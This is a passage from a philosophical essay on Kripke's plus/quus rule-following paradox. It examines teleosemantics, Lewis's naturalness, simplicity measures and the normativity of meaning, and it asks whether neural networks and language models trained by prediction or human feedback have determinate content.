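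This combination still can't rule out quounting if quounting differs from counting only for groups too large to count. It also doesn't explain mistakes. If 0011 means whatever causes it, a turnstile that counts a large suitcase as a person is correct. We can call this a mistake because the company that installed the turnstile wanted to count people. But we can't explain in the same way why neurons that respond to bears are mistaken when they respond to tree stumps, because nobody installed them.

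## Can evolution, design or training supply the standard of correctness?

Neurons that respond to bears may have a standard of correctness, even though nobody installed them, if evolution gave them a function in the sense of a purpose. "Function" can also mean what a thing does. Burgess finds both meanings in the *Oxford English Dictionary* and illustrates them with hearts. The Jarvik artificial heart is for circulating blood, because its inventor built it to do that. A natural heart also circulates blood, but Burgess thinks that if natural selection produced it, we can say only that this is what it does, since nobody intended it to.

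Teleosemantics is a family of theories in which content depends on what a state or mechanism was selected to do. Its supporters think Burgess abandons the appeal to purpose too soon. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only the pumping kept animals alive and so explains why there are still hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that has stopped still has that function but is failing to perform it. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply this idea to neurons in the visual cortex that evolution selected because they respond to edges. If one fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents what is there.

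### The hoverfly's rule

In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, Millikan (1990) uses this notion of function to answer Kripke's skeptic. Millikan says that to mean to follow a rule is to have the purpose of following it. Putting every purpose into words would restart the regress of instructions, so some purposes must be unexpressed, and Millikan argues that these are biological.

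Her example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after passing females. He doesn't chase a female directly but turns to intercept her, according to this rule:

> turn = angle of the image − (angular velocity of the image ÷ 10) ± 180°

The angle is the distance of her image from the centre of his retina, and the angular velocity is how many degrees the image moves per second. If the image is at 60° and moves at 100° per second, the rule gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, a turn of 130°. The rule works because females are all about the same size and fly at about 8 metres per second, and males accelerate at a steady rate.

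Millikan then raises the skeptic's objection. Suppose no female has ever approached at an angle that made her image move clockwise at between 500° and 510° per second. Every past successful chase then also fits the "quoverfly rule", under which the male turns as before unless the velocity falls in this gap, in which case he stays where he is. Millikan replies that the quoverfly rule doesn't explain why males caught females, because its exception adds nothing to the explanation. Similarly, the colour of a red, fur-lined coat doesn't help explain why it is warm. The mechanism survived because it made males follow the simpler rule, so that is the rule they have the purpose of following.

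Millikan goes further and supposes that every normal male has a blind spot for these velocities. The quoverfly rule then fits all their dispositions as well as all their past behaviour. Her answer is the same, because staying put never helped a male to reproduce. A male that doesn't react in his blind spot still fails to fulfil his purpose. If she is right, a limit built into every member of a species can still be a failure, whereas the eight-bit adder's circuit could not show that overflow was a failure.

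A purpose also doesn't depend on how often an animal achieves it. Male hoverflies chase pebbles and distant birds more often than females, but only the chases that ended with a female produced more hoverflies. Very few sperm reach an egg, but their tails are still for reaching one. A crippled male hoverfly has no disposition to follow the turning rule, but following it is still one of his purposes. Warren, by contrast, had to find the standard in what a person overwhelmingly tends to do.

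### From hoverflies to "plus"

Nobody's ancestors survived because they meant addition by "plus", so Millikan has to show how a creature can acquire a biological purpose that none of its ancestors had. Rats, for example, have evolved to follow the rule "if you fall ill after eating a substance, don't eat anything with that taste again". If a rat eats soap and falls ill, it acquires the purpose of avoiding whatever tastes like soap, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before. The general rule and the rat's experience together entail the rule "don't eat anything that tastes like soap". The rat acquires this purpose even if an infection, not the soap, made it ill.

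Millikan thinks that people learn "plus" in a similar way. Evolution gave us very general mechanisms for forming concepts, and these mechanisms and our arithmetic lessons together give us the purpose of adding. This is a better account of Smith, who always forgets to carry. If her lessons gave her the purpose of carrying, then she is like the crippled hoverfly, and "28" is a mistake however often she repeats it.

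But Millikan leaves it to psychologists to say what the general rules are, and the answer to the skeptic depends on them. We can derive the rule about soap because we can state the rat's general rule. A child's lessons contain finitely many sums, which fit quus as well as plus. If the child's inborn rule is to do what the teacher does, we need to know what the teacher means, and if it is to find the simplest pattern in the examples, we need to know what makes one pattern simpler than another. In a footnote, Millikan considers how she knows that we don't all mean quus. She replies that if we did, "plus" would mean quus, and our statement that we all mean plus would still be true. This shows that nobody can report the difference between meaning plus and meaning quus, but it doesn't explain what that difference is.

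### Does selection reach beyond the cases that occurred?

Hoverflies have caught females only finitely many times, so the finitude problem could return. Millikan says males reproduced only when they followed the turning rule. But they also followed the quoverfly rule on each of those occasions, because the two rules differ only in the gap. Her argument therefore has to rest on the comparison with the red coat.

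That comparison excludes the instruction to stay put, which never helped any male. But the turning rule's instructions for velocities in the gap have never helped any male either. The skeptic can propose a third rule, which has instructions for turning at all other velocities and none for the gap. Every instruction in this rule could have helped some male. If this is the male's rule, a male that stays put in the gap is neither right nor wrong. The corresponding proposal for "+" is that there is no correct answer when the numbers are too large for anyone to add.

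The best reply on Millikan's behalf is that the reason a practice succeeded can cover cases that have never come up. The turns worked because of the geometry of two moving bodies, which is the same at 505° per second as at 495°. Similarly, a trader who adds 19 and 19 benefits from answering 38 because two heaps of 19 make a heap of 38, and heaps combine in the same way whether or not anyone can count them.

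The skeptic will say that the trader benefits because the answer matches the result of *quounting* the heap. To rule this out, we have to say that the number of things in a heap is a real feature of the world and the quounted number an artificial one. Millikan admits that she assumes a distinction between natural properties and artificial, grue-like ones, and that without it the quoverfly rule might not count as the more complicated of the two. She replies that her task is to solve Kripke's paradox, not to defend common-sense ontology. That is fair, but it means that selection can't solve the finitude problem without a theory of naturalness.

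### What the frog's detector is for

A frog flicks its tongue at small dark things that move past, and will swallow lead pellets if someone rolls them by. If the brain state behind this behavior means whatever causes it, then it means "fly or pellet", and the frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and it is the same problem that made "horse" mean "horse or cow on a dark night".

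Teleosemantics can exclude the pellets, because only flies fed the frog's ancestors. But Jerry Fodor objected that selection doesn't determine whether the frog is detecting flies, food or small dark moving things. Where frogs evolved, nearly all the small dark moving things were flies, and the flies were food. A frog that detected any one of these also detected the others, and left just as many descendants. The three descriptions apply to different things only when someone introduces pellets, which are small, dark and moving but are neither flies nor food.

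Supporters of teleosemantics disagree about which description to choose. According to Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Karen Neander held that a toad's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, because it was selected for responding to such things. On this view, a toad that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly and had bad luck. Millikan, by contrast, thinks that a male hoverfly has two kinds of rule among his purposes. The "proximal" rule is to respond in a certain way to a moving spot on his retina, and the "distal" rule is to catch females. A male that darts after a pebble follows the proximal rule perfectly but fails at the distal one.

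This is reasonable as a claim about purposes, since one act can serve several. It isn't enough for a theory of content, because the frog's state either correctly applies to a pellet or doesn't. How the rest of the frog uses the state may help. The frog swallows and digests what it catches, and digestion succeeds only with food, which favours "food" over "fly" as the content. But somebody who starts from what the eye detects will still favour "small, dark and moving".

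### A man without a history

Donald Davidson's story of Swampman (1987) raises a different difficulty. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, rearranges its molecules into an exact copy of Davidson, who dies in the same storm. Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and answers "125" when they ask for 68 + 57. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes him as physically and functionally indistinguishable from an ordinary person, but without the history that fixes content according to teleosemantics. Evolution didn't select his brain, and nobody taught him arithmetic. If content requires such a history, Swampman means nothing by "plus".

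Many people find this hard to believe. Millikan holds that functions always derive from history, so she has to accept it, at least until Swampman has lived long enough to acquire a history of his own. One can argue that we shouldn't choose between theories based on our intuitions about such an unlikely creature, just as we wouldn't use a perfect accidental copy of a banknote to decide what makes money genuine.

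Functionalists face a more definite problem. Davidson and Swampman have the same dispositions, the same mechanism and, after the storm, the same connections to the world. If only one of them means addition, then functional role doesn't settle content, unless we extend the role to include the past. A functionalist can still say that a state's role makes it a belief while its history gives it content. But this gives up functional role semantics and implies that nobody could find out what a system means by examining how it works now.

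### Does training count as selection?

A trained neural network does have a history. Training repeatedly compares the network's outputs with a target and adjusts its weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The weights are numbers that determine how strongly the network's parts affect one another. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a form of selection, because weights that reduce the loss persist, as traits that improve fitness do. On their view, the function of an arrangement of weights is whatever it did to reduce the loss. They note that mutations are random while training moves the weights in a chosen direction, but they don't think teleosemantics requires randomness.

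Hearts spread because animals with good hearts had more offspring, whereas training usually alters a single network, which leaves no offspring. This difference seems to matter little, because developers keep and copy the versions that perform well, and an animal's own learning doesn't produce offspring either. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that on some leading theories learning can supply the necessary history without selection. A network whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match a trained network's exactly would lack that history, as Swampman does.

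*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that selection can fix a state's content only if the rest of the system already uses the state in an organized way. The hoverfly's muscles use the signal from its retina. In a network, later layers have to use what earlier layers produce. Researchers have found this in models trained on board games. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of Othello moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. A second program could tell from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. In a 2026 summary of their work, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that such states affect which moves these models produce. The legal moves depend on the position, so training to predict moves would favour states that track the position.

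### What is a language model for?

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a collection of text. If its function is prediction, the standard of correctness is the text. Suppose most documents that begin a certain sentence end it with a popular falsehood. A model that predicts the falsehood performs its function correctly. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) makes this point about training on text, which adjusts the model according to which words are probable. Probable statements are often true, but this training doesn't reward the model for their truth.

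*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) says that a teleosemanticist must find functions directed at particular things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for them in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training. People rank several of the model's answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and further training adjusts the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. The ranking criteria usually include honesty or truthfulness. On this account, predicting words is only the model's proximate function, a means to its ultimate function of producing true statements. When the model says something false, it fails at its ultimate function and misrepresents the world.

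*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) disagrees. It concludes that states in a model trained only on text represent statistics about which words occur together, and that later training redirects those states toward human beliefs rather than the world.

One could defend Coelho Mollo and Millière's view by saying that the people who rank a model's answers are like a male hoverfly's retina. Females affect him only through spots of light, but catching them is still one of his purposes. Likewise, truth could be a model's goal even if it affects training only through people's rankings. The comparison fails because the two kinds of error have different consequences. A hoverfly that catches a pebble gets no offspring from it, whereas a model that tells people a falsehood they believe gets the full reward. Plus and quus agree on every past sum, but "say what is true" and "say what people will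 approve" sometimes conflict during training, and in those cases training rewards the answer people approve.

So the case for true answers as the standard is strongest where people check the facts before ranking, because truth then helps to explain the reward, and weakest where they share a misconception. Using a program to mark answers removes human opinion, but the program can also be wrong. If we used the eight-bit adder to mark a network's sums, training would reward the network for answering 44 to 200 + 100.

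Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that a model can also acquire a function from the examples in a prompt. If someone lists colour names with the numbers computers use for them, then asks for cyan's number, the colour itself determines whether the answer is right. No weights change, so nothing is selected. The closest comparison is the rat, which gained a new purpose from its inborn rule and recent experience together. But if training gave the model only the general purpose of predicting text, its new purpose is to predict what would come next in such a list.

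### When the training data fits two functions

Suppose a network learns to add from all 10,000 pairs of whole numbers below 100. Addition fits the training data perfectly, but so does a version of quus that gives 5 when either number is 100 or more. The loss depends only on the network's answers to the training questions, so no amount of training on them can favour one function over the other.

Millikan would look at how the network achieved its low loss. Suppose it adds column by column, but also has a part that outputs 5 for larger numbers. That part never reduced the loss, so producing 5 is not one of its functions, and the network fails when it answers 5 to 150 + 20. If the network has instead stored the 10,000 answers, nothing in it worked by adding, and its history gives it no function for larger numbers. Two networks trained on identical data can therefore have different functions,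 depending on the mechanism that training produced. Numbers too long for the mechanism to handle raise the question of the hoverfly's gap again.

The developers' intentions seem to offer a simpler standard, since a network, unlike a brain, has developers who can say they wanted addition. On this view, 5 is a mistake even if the network merely stored its answers, and 44 is a mistake even though the adder that marked the sums rewarded it. Intentions also help with the disjunction problem. If every training photograph of a cow shows grass, training can't distinguish detecting cows from detecting cows on grass. But the developers wanted the network to detect cows, so it makes a mistake if it misses a cow on a beach.

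But a designer's intention is itself a state with content. The skeptic will ask what makes it an intention to build a machine that adds rather than one that quadds, so appealing to designers' intentions can't give a reductive account of content. At most, designers can pass on to machines whatever determinacy people's thoughts already have.

Developers also have fewer relevant intentions than engineers do. The engineer who designed the eight-bit adder decided what every wire would stand for. The developer of a neural network chooses the data, architecture and loss, and training finds the weights. The developer may intend the answers to be sums without intending any internal state to stand for a carried 1, or for anything else. These intentions then set a standard for the network's answers but not for its internal states. If those states have content, it has to come from something else, such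 as their role and history in training. Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that this content may be partly or wholly "alien", because a network can track features that help it predict or earn rewards without dividing up the world as people do.

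## Can naturalness or rational interpretation rule out the deviant meaning?

Millikan relied on a distinction between natural properties and artificial ones like grue, but left its defence to others. David Lewis had drawn such a distinction in 1983, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*. For Lewis, a property is natural to the extent that the things that share it really resemble one another. Having a certain electric charge is perfectly natural. Being green is much less natural, and being grue is less natural still, because one grue thing may be green and another blue. Lewis thought that these differences do not depend on human language or interests, and that fundamental physics is our best guide to the perfectly natural properties.

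Lewis used the distinction to defend what he called the naive solution to Kripke's puzzle. On this solution, someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get big, while someone who quadds starts doing something different. An ordinary person has no intention to do different things in different cases, so the person intends to add. The skeptic will object that a quadder who answers 5 is also going on in the same way, by quadding. Lewis replies that instances of adding really are all alike in a way that instances of quadding are not. Quadding is adding if the numbers are small *or* giving 5 if they are not, which makes it "worse by a disjunction" and therefore less eligible, meaning less suited to be what someone intends or means.

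You then mean addition by default. You could still mean quaddition, for instance if you decided to take it up to tease philosophers, but you would have to say or think something that fits quaddition better. Kripke's skeptic found nothing in the person that favours plus over quus, but for Lewis, plus doesn't need such support if nothing favours quus either. This answer also applies to Swampman, because naturalness doesn't depend on anyone's past.

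Naturalness might even outweigh some of a person's answers. Smith, who forgets to carry, gives answers that fit addition without carrying. But that function depends on how we write numbers. Adding 19 and 19 without carrying gives 28 in ordinary notation and 0 in binary, whereas their sum is 38 however we write it. Addition is more natural, so Smith may mean addition and be making mistakes. But Lewis doesn't say how many wrong answers a given amount of naturalness can outweigh, so the proposal leaves Smith's case open.

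### Solving for Karl

The proposal belongs to a larger project that Lewis set out in 1974. Suppose we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, but nothing about his mind. The problem of radical interpretation is to work out from the physical facts what Karl believes, desires and means. (In his 2025 paper *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers poses a similar problem for AI systems, which he calls "thought logging".) Lewis's answer is a form of interpretationism, the view that Karl has the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation of him assigns, whether or not anyone carries out that interpretation.

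A good interpretation must fit the functional roles of Karl's states. If a state is an intention to raise his hand, it should typically make his hand go up. If round things in front of his eyes typically cause a state, that state is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round. Lewis argued that fit alone would not rule out absurd interpretations, because a mistake about someone's beliefs can cancel out a mistake about their desires.

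Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, gives the example of Mary, who orders mushroom soup. Perhaps she wants soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking, and believes that this is what the restaurant serves. With some invented numbers for how likely she thinks each possibility is, and how much she would like it, the two interpretations look like this:

| What the soup does when nobody is looking | Sensible interpretation | Perverse interpretation |
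|---|---|---|
| Stays soup | probability 0.9, value 10 | probability 0.1, value 0 |
| Turns into a kangaroo | probability 0.1, value 0 | probability 0.9, value 10 |

To find how much Mary expects to like her order, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. Both interpretations give 9, so both explain why she orders the soup. She can't tell which interpretation is right by looking, because the possibilities differ only when nobody is looking. She may say that she wants ordinary soup, but perhaps she thinks "ordinary soup" means the kind that turns into a kangaroo.

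Lewis therefore adds a principle of charity, which favours interpretations that give people attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived their life. Charity doesn't require true beliefs, since someone who has been systematically deceived should have false ones. Naturalness matters here because it is more reasonable to conclude that emeralds are green than that they are grue.

According to Lewis, what someone believes depends partly on the functional roles of their states and partly on how eligible the possible contents are. A functionalist who accepts this can still give a reductive account, because naturalness isn't a semantic notion. But they have to give up the claim that functional role alone determines content, since eligibility is a property of the contents, not of the system.

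### Words or thoughts?

Philosophers often credit Lewis with a more direct view, "reference magnetism", on which a word means whatever best combines naturalness and fit with our use of the word. Lewis defends something like this in reply to Hilary Putnam, who had argued that if an interpretation of our language only has to make our best theory true, far too many interpretations will succeed. Lewis answered that the right interpretation must also assign reasonably natural properties to our words.

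Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Against Magnetism* (2013) that Lewis never held this view and was only answering Putnam on Putnam's own terms. Elsewhere, Lewis held that a sentence's truth conditions depend on conventions, which consist of people's beliefs and expectations about one another. In a later blog post, *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz admits that he misdescribed a footnote that counts against this reading. In that footnote, Lewis writes that some things are by nature more eligible than others to be "referents or objects of thought".

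Weatherson argues in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* that naturalness affects meaning indirectly. It affects what it is reasonable to believe, which affects what beliefs a charitable interpreter will attribute to people, and those beliefs help determine what their words mean. On this view, "use plus naturalness" is a useful rule of thumb that fails in extreme cases. Williams described one such case in 2007, an interpretation on which all our sentences are about a mathematical structure and the properties it assigns are quite natural. Weatherson replies with an example in which O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge", and Daniels hears this and walks to the fridge. If O'Leary had made a claim about a mathematical structure, it would be hard to explain why Daniels went.

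Weatherson also distinguishes two senses of "natural". In Lewis's official sense, properties are natural if things that share them resemble each other in ways that matter to physics. In the other sense, properties are natural if they are suitable for drawing conclusions from experience, as colours are, although they matter little to physics. Weatherson argues that only naturalness in the second sense helps to determine meaning.

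In *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Williams (2011) sees more continuity in Lewis's views. In 1975 Lewis held that the correct account of what the words in a language mean is just the best one, and that simplicity is part of what makes an account best. On Williams's reading, Lewis later used naturalness as an objective measure of simplicity.

The disagreement matters less for quus than for most words. Schwarz accepts that naturalness plays one direct role in Lewis's theory of language. Some sentences are too long for anyone to understand, so nobody has any expectations about when to use them. In 1992 Lewis proposed that the meaning of such sentences is determined by the most natural extension of the rules for shorter ones. Plus and the redefined quus differ only on questions about inaccessible numbers, which are also too long for anyone to understand.

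### Is adding natural?

Boghossian doubts that Lewis's idea applies to arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that he can see "no obvious notion of naturalness" that would cover both properties like charge and mathematical functions. Electrons resemble one another and obey laws, but it is unclear what would make one set of triples of numbers more natural than another.

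Lewis may not need functions to be natural. *Against Magnetism* points out that he never called the abstract function of addition more natural than quaddition. He compared adding and quadding, which are things people do. Weatherson's version makes this reply even easier, because planning to treat numbers differently above some limit for no reason would be unreasonable, and charity requires us not to attribute unreasonable plans. We can see that such a plan is odd without knowing whether functions can resemble one another.

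The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a different worry, that if the structure of reality guarantees what we mean, the speaker contributes nothing. This is unfair to Lewis in ordinary cases. A speaker who calls leaves "green" and refuses to call the sky "green" has already ruled out most properties, and naturalness only has to settle which of the rest is meant. The worry is closer to the truth for inaccessible numbers, because the speaker has no disposition that separates the rival meanings. But no theory could find a contribution from the speaker there unless, like Lewis's, it counts the fact that the speaker has never made an exception.

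The same entry also raises the question of how we could know what we mean. You know immediately that 125 fits what you mean by "+", without surveying your past answers and inferring that addition is the most natural function that fits them. A defender of Lewis can reply that we often know about a state without knowing what it consists in, as people knew when they were thirsty long before anyone understood the physiology. And if naturalness determines what "addition" means in your thoughts, it also does so in the thought "I mean addition by 'plus'", so that thought will be true.

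This explains why people are seldom wrong about what they mean, but not why answering "125" feels justified rather than lucky. Williams concedes something similar. Lewis's theory explains how a linguist could find out what a word means, since the linguist looks for the best theory and the best theory fixes the meaning. Ordinary speakers don't look for the best theory, so their knowledge needs a separate explanation.

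Burgess finds the view of Lewis's followers hard to believe and can respond only with an "incredulous stare". He compares reality, as they see it, to a crystal with planes along which it will split. Our use of a word is like a light tap on one small part of the surface. The tap can't trace a line across the whole crystal, but it may be enough to split it along one of the planes, and every later use is then right or wrong depending on where the split runs.

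Lewis's best defence is that we need the distinction between natural and unnatural properties for more than explaining meaning. He also used it to explain which regularities are laws and which events are causes. Weatherson argues that nobody can do without some version of it. Without one, Goodman's puzzle about grue has no answer, and seeing green emeralds gives you no reason to expect the next one to be green. This is a convincing argument for distinguishing good generalizations from bad ones, but it doesn't establish that the distinction exists independently of us, which is the claim Burgess finds hard to believe. Weatherson allows that it might depend on how humans actually generalize.

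### Would simplicity do instead?

Someone who shares Burgess's reaction could drop naturalness and say that people mean the simplest function that fits their answers. Kripke considered this proposal and, according to Burgess, worried that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity and that any measure humans adopted would itself need interpreting.

Computer science offers a precise measure. The description length of a function, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. In familiar programming languages, a program for quus is a program for plus with a test added, so quus comes out longer. But the result depends on the language. Let "nus" be the function that makes up for what quus leaves out:

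> x nus y = 5, if x and y are both less than 57
>
> x nus y = x + y, otherwise

Now imagine a language with basic symbols for quus and nus but none for plus. Its users could define plus like this:

> x + y = x quus y, if x and y are both less than 57
>
> x + y = x nus y, otherwise

In this language quus takes a single symbol, and it is plus that seems worse by a disjunction.

The usual reply is the invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s. Let A and B be two languages in which one can write any program, and let K(f) be the length of the shortest program for f in each. Then there is a constant c such that, for every computable function f:

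> |K_A(f) − K_B(f)| ≤ c

This is because someone can write a program in A that translates programs from B. Putting this translator in front of any program in B turns it into a program in A, so the length in A is never more than the length in B plus the length of the translator. The same is true in the other direction. We can let c be the length of the longer translator, which doesn't depend on f.

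If the shortest programs are a billion bits long and c is 1,000, the choice of language hardly matters. But plus and quus both have very short programs. Suppose they take 50 and 80 bits in A. The theorem allows B to be a language in which plus takes 60 bits and quus takes 10. Changing languages can lengthen one program by up to c and shorten the other by up to c, so the order is guaranteed to stay the same only if the original difference is more than 2c. Here the difference is 30 bits and 2c is 2,000.

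Moving the limit from 57 to an enormous number doesn't help much, because many enormous numbers have short descriptions, such as 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 100.

We therefore have to choose a language. Williams considers using English, but it is hard to see why English should determine what French speakers mean. If they apply "vert" to slightly bluer things than we call "green", their word should mean a slightly bluer colour, whether or not English has a short name for it. Lewis chooses a language whose basic predicates all stand for perfectly natural properties, but this brings back naturalness, which simplicity was supposed to replace.

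A functionalist might prefer to use the brain's own "language" and ask which function takes the least circuitry. This would keep the answer inside the system and rule out the original quus, which needs an extra part, but it wouldn't rule out the redefined quus, because the same circuit fits both that function and addition.

### What if several interpretations are equally good?

W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson accepted that more than one interpretation would remain possible. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist studying an unknown language, whose speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The linguist could translate this as "rabbit" or as "undetached part of a rabbit", and adjust the translation of other words, such as those for "same" and "another", to match. Quine argued that rival translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further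 fact would make one of them correct.

Davidson's version covers beliefs and desires as well as words, and uses charity to narrow the choice of interpretation. Chalmers notes that Davidson's interpreter may use only behaviour, whereas Lewis's may use every physical fact about Karl. Davidson thought the remaining indeterminacy was harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which give different numbers for the same temperature.

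We can construct such rivals by pairing every object with a different one, its partner. If "Felix" refers to Felix's partner, and "is a cat" is true of the partners of cats, then "Felix is a cat" is still true exactly when Felix is a cat. If we reinterpret every other name and predicate in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth conditions. Williams remarks that "that puffin" could then refer to a small furry creature orbiting Alpha Centauri. Reading "3" as a name for 6 is the same kind of reinterpretation.

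Unlike quus, these rivals never change which sentences are correct. Quine also made a stronger claim, closer to Kripke's, that acceptable translations of a whole sentence might differ even in whether it is true. But Quine considered only speakers' behaviour and dispositions to behave, while Kripke's skeptic also considers their whole mental life. Quine and Davidson went on interpreting people and treated what the good interpretations share as settled, whereas Kripke's skeptic concludes that nobody means anything.

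A functionalist could take Davidson's attitude to the redefined quus. On every good interpretation, 125 is the right answer to 68 + 57, so that answer is determinate. Only addition problems that nobody could ever read would lack a right answer. This position is coherent, though most people who learn to add think that any two numbers have a sum.

Rational interpretation can do better than this, because people accept general laws, including the two equations for addition, as well as particular sums. Every correct sum follows from these equations by logic, however large the numbers. So an interpretation that makes the equations true and gives words like "every" and "if" their usual meanings can't make a correct sum false.

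The reordered sequence 123, 124, 126, 125, 127 is one of Davidson's harmless rivals. It seemed to be an exception because it made 68 + 57 equal 126. But people also accept that "125" names the number after 124. On the reordered reading, "125" must then name 126, so "125" is again the right answer.

The skeptic therefore has to reinterpret the logical words. Schwarz notes that Putnam's argument took the meaning of these words for granted, and that Lewis complained Putnam had no right to. Deriving the sum of two inaccessible numbers from the equations would take more steps than anyone could follow. So a reading on which the rules of logic stop applying in very long derivations fits everything people say and do. To exclude it, we need Lewis's idea that the rules for short sentences extend to long ones in the most natural way. This is still an appeal to naturalness, but a much smaller one than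 claiming that addition is objectively more natural than every rival function.

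## Does meaning require a norm or conscious experience that functional roles leave out?

Some philosophers would object that functionalists describe the wrong kind of fact, even if naturalness settles which answers are right for numbers too large for anyone to compute with. One group holds that what people mean determines what they ought to say, and that no list of causes and effects includes facts about what people ought to say. Another holds that thoughts get their content from conscious experience, which such a list also leaves out.

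We can test these claims by imagining a machine that feels nothing, but whose states interact with one another and with its surroundings exactly as those of a person who adds do. Some functionalists think such a machine is impossible, because they explain feelings by functional role too. If it is possible, we can ask whether it means addition by "+".

### What I will answer and what I should answer

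Suppose I mean addition by "+" and someone asks me for 68 + 57. A dispositionalist takes my meaning addition to imply that I will answer "125", at least in suitable conditions. Kripke objects that tiredness or the size of the numbers may stop me from giving the sum. On his view, my meaning addition implies that I *should* answer "125" if I intend to accord with what I meant. He concludes that the relation of meaning to future action is "normative, not descriptive". If so, choosing the dispositions more carefully won't help, because even the best choice only describes what I would do.

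But "should" covers several things:

- **A correctness condition:** if "+" means addition, "125" is a true answer and "5" is a false one.
- **An instrumental ought:** if I want to tell the truth, I should answer "125".
- **A categorical ought:** I should not answer "5", whatever I want.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (Glüer and Wikforss, 2009) points out that nobody disputes that meaning involves correctness conditions. Instrumental oughts are also easy to accept, but they don't make meaning special. Boghossian's *Is Meaning Normative?* remarks that if it is raining and you don't want to get wet, you should take your umbrella, but this doesn't make rain a normative matter. Kripke's objection therefore needs the categorical ought, although his wording, "if I intend", fits the instrumental one better.

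### Do words come with obligations?

In 1989 Boghossian argued that if "green" means green, it applies correctly only to green things, and he took this to imply directly that there are truths about how a speaker should behave. The obligation can't be to apply "green" to every green thing, because nobody could do that. Whiting, in *What is the Normativity of Meaning?*, states it as a permission and a prohibition. If "red" means red, you may apply it to a thing that is red, and you ought not to apply it to a thing that isn't. The prohibition holds regardless of what you want, but other reasons can outweigh it. For example, if calling a blue thing "red" were the only way to save your children's lives, you should do it. Whiting connects the prohibition with the norm that people ought to assert only what is true, since to apply "red" to something is to assert that it is red.

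Anandi Hattiangadi objects that the supposed obligation disappears when nobody cares about it. Suppose a man on a train tells a stranger that his red suitcase is green, and neither of them cares whether this is true. A weightier obligation can override a genuine one, but lack of interest can't. According to *On Semantic Correctness and Semantic Prescriptions*, Hattiangadi concludes that the only oughts here depend on wanting to speak truly or to communicate. Whiting replies that the man has still violated an obligation, though not a serious one. Claudine Verheggen finds this unconvincing. She argues that people who deliberately misapply a word do so because of what they mean by it, so we have no *semantic* reason to criticise them.

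Glüer and Wikforss question whether "ought" follows from "correct". We sometimes use "correct" to say that someone did as they should, but we can also use it just to sort things into two kinds. Calling a red suitcase "green" is incorrect in the sense that the remark is false, but it doesn't follow that the speaker broke a rule of language. Whiting and others answer with a distinction of Gideon Rosen's. When a pianist plays the notes of the *Moonlight Sonata*, calling the performance correct means both that those notes were played and that playing them is what makes such a performance correct. Glüer and Wikforss reply that both notions of correctness sort uses of a word in the same way, so we need a reason to think that a theory of meaning requires the richer notion.

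Baker finds no reason in our intuitions about the word "meaning" to think that the concept is normative. Imagine people on another planet who use "good" to recommend things, as we do, but apply it to different things. Many philosophers would say that these people disagree with us about what is good, which suggests that the concept of good is normative. The same kind of thought experiment about "meaning" doesn't produce a similar intuition.

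By 2005 Boghossian had changed his mind. If I want to mislead you about 68 + 57, I should not answer "125". There may be a moral rule against misleading people, but it doesn't come from the meaning of "+". This later view is more convincing, because a liar who answers "5" understands "+" and relies on the listener to understand it too. The lie would be just as bad if the liar nodded when asked whether the answer was 5, so if there is a norm of truth here, it governs what we assert, with or without words.

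Some philosophers accept that there are semantic norms but deny that they concern truth. Whiting describes Mike, who mistakes a female fox for a male cat and calls it a "vixen" because he thinks the word means "male cat". What he says is true, yet he seems to have misused the word. Bekki mistakes a male cat for a female fox and calls it a "vixen". What she says is false, but she has made no mistake about the word. *Semantic Normativity, Properly So Called* (2024) argues that any semantic norms that don't concern truth depend on norms that do. Either way, they don't raise a new difficulty for functionalists, because Mike's mistake is a mismatch between his belief and the word he uses to express it, and a theory that can give the content of both can describe the mismatch.

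### Is belief different?

Boghossian still thinks that one categorical ought is real. People can knowingly assert something false, but belief by its nature aims at truth, so we ought to believe only what is true, regardless of what we want. We can't follow this norm directly, so we follow others, such as believing what the evidence supports. Similarly, traders who aim to buy low and sell high have to rely on indicators of where a price will go.

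This norm concerns belief, though, and other states have content too. Boghossian's example is Ebenezer, who wants Howard Dean to be the next president. He might also just consider the idea without wanting it to be true or believing that it is. Content alone doesn't make either state one that he ought or ought not to be in. So content itself is normative only if we have to understand it through belief.

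Boghossian gives some reasons to think that the concept of desire depends on the concept of belief, and not the other way around. We can imagine a creature that has beliefs and no desires, but it is hard to imagine one that has desires and no beliefs. And if I now want it to snow, I can't already believe that it is snowing. He points out that this would be a problem for functionalists who explain the two concepts together. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence from developmental psychology that children acquire the concept of desire first. Psychofunctionalists can also reply that the order in which people grasp two concepts doesn't settle how the states themselves work.

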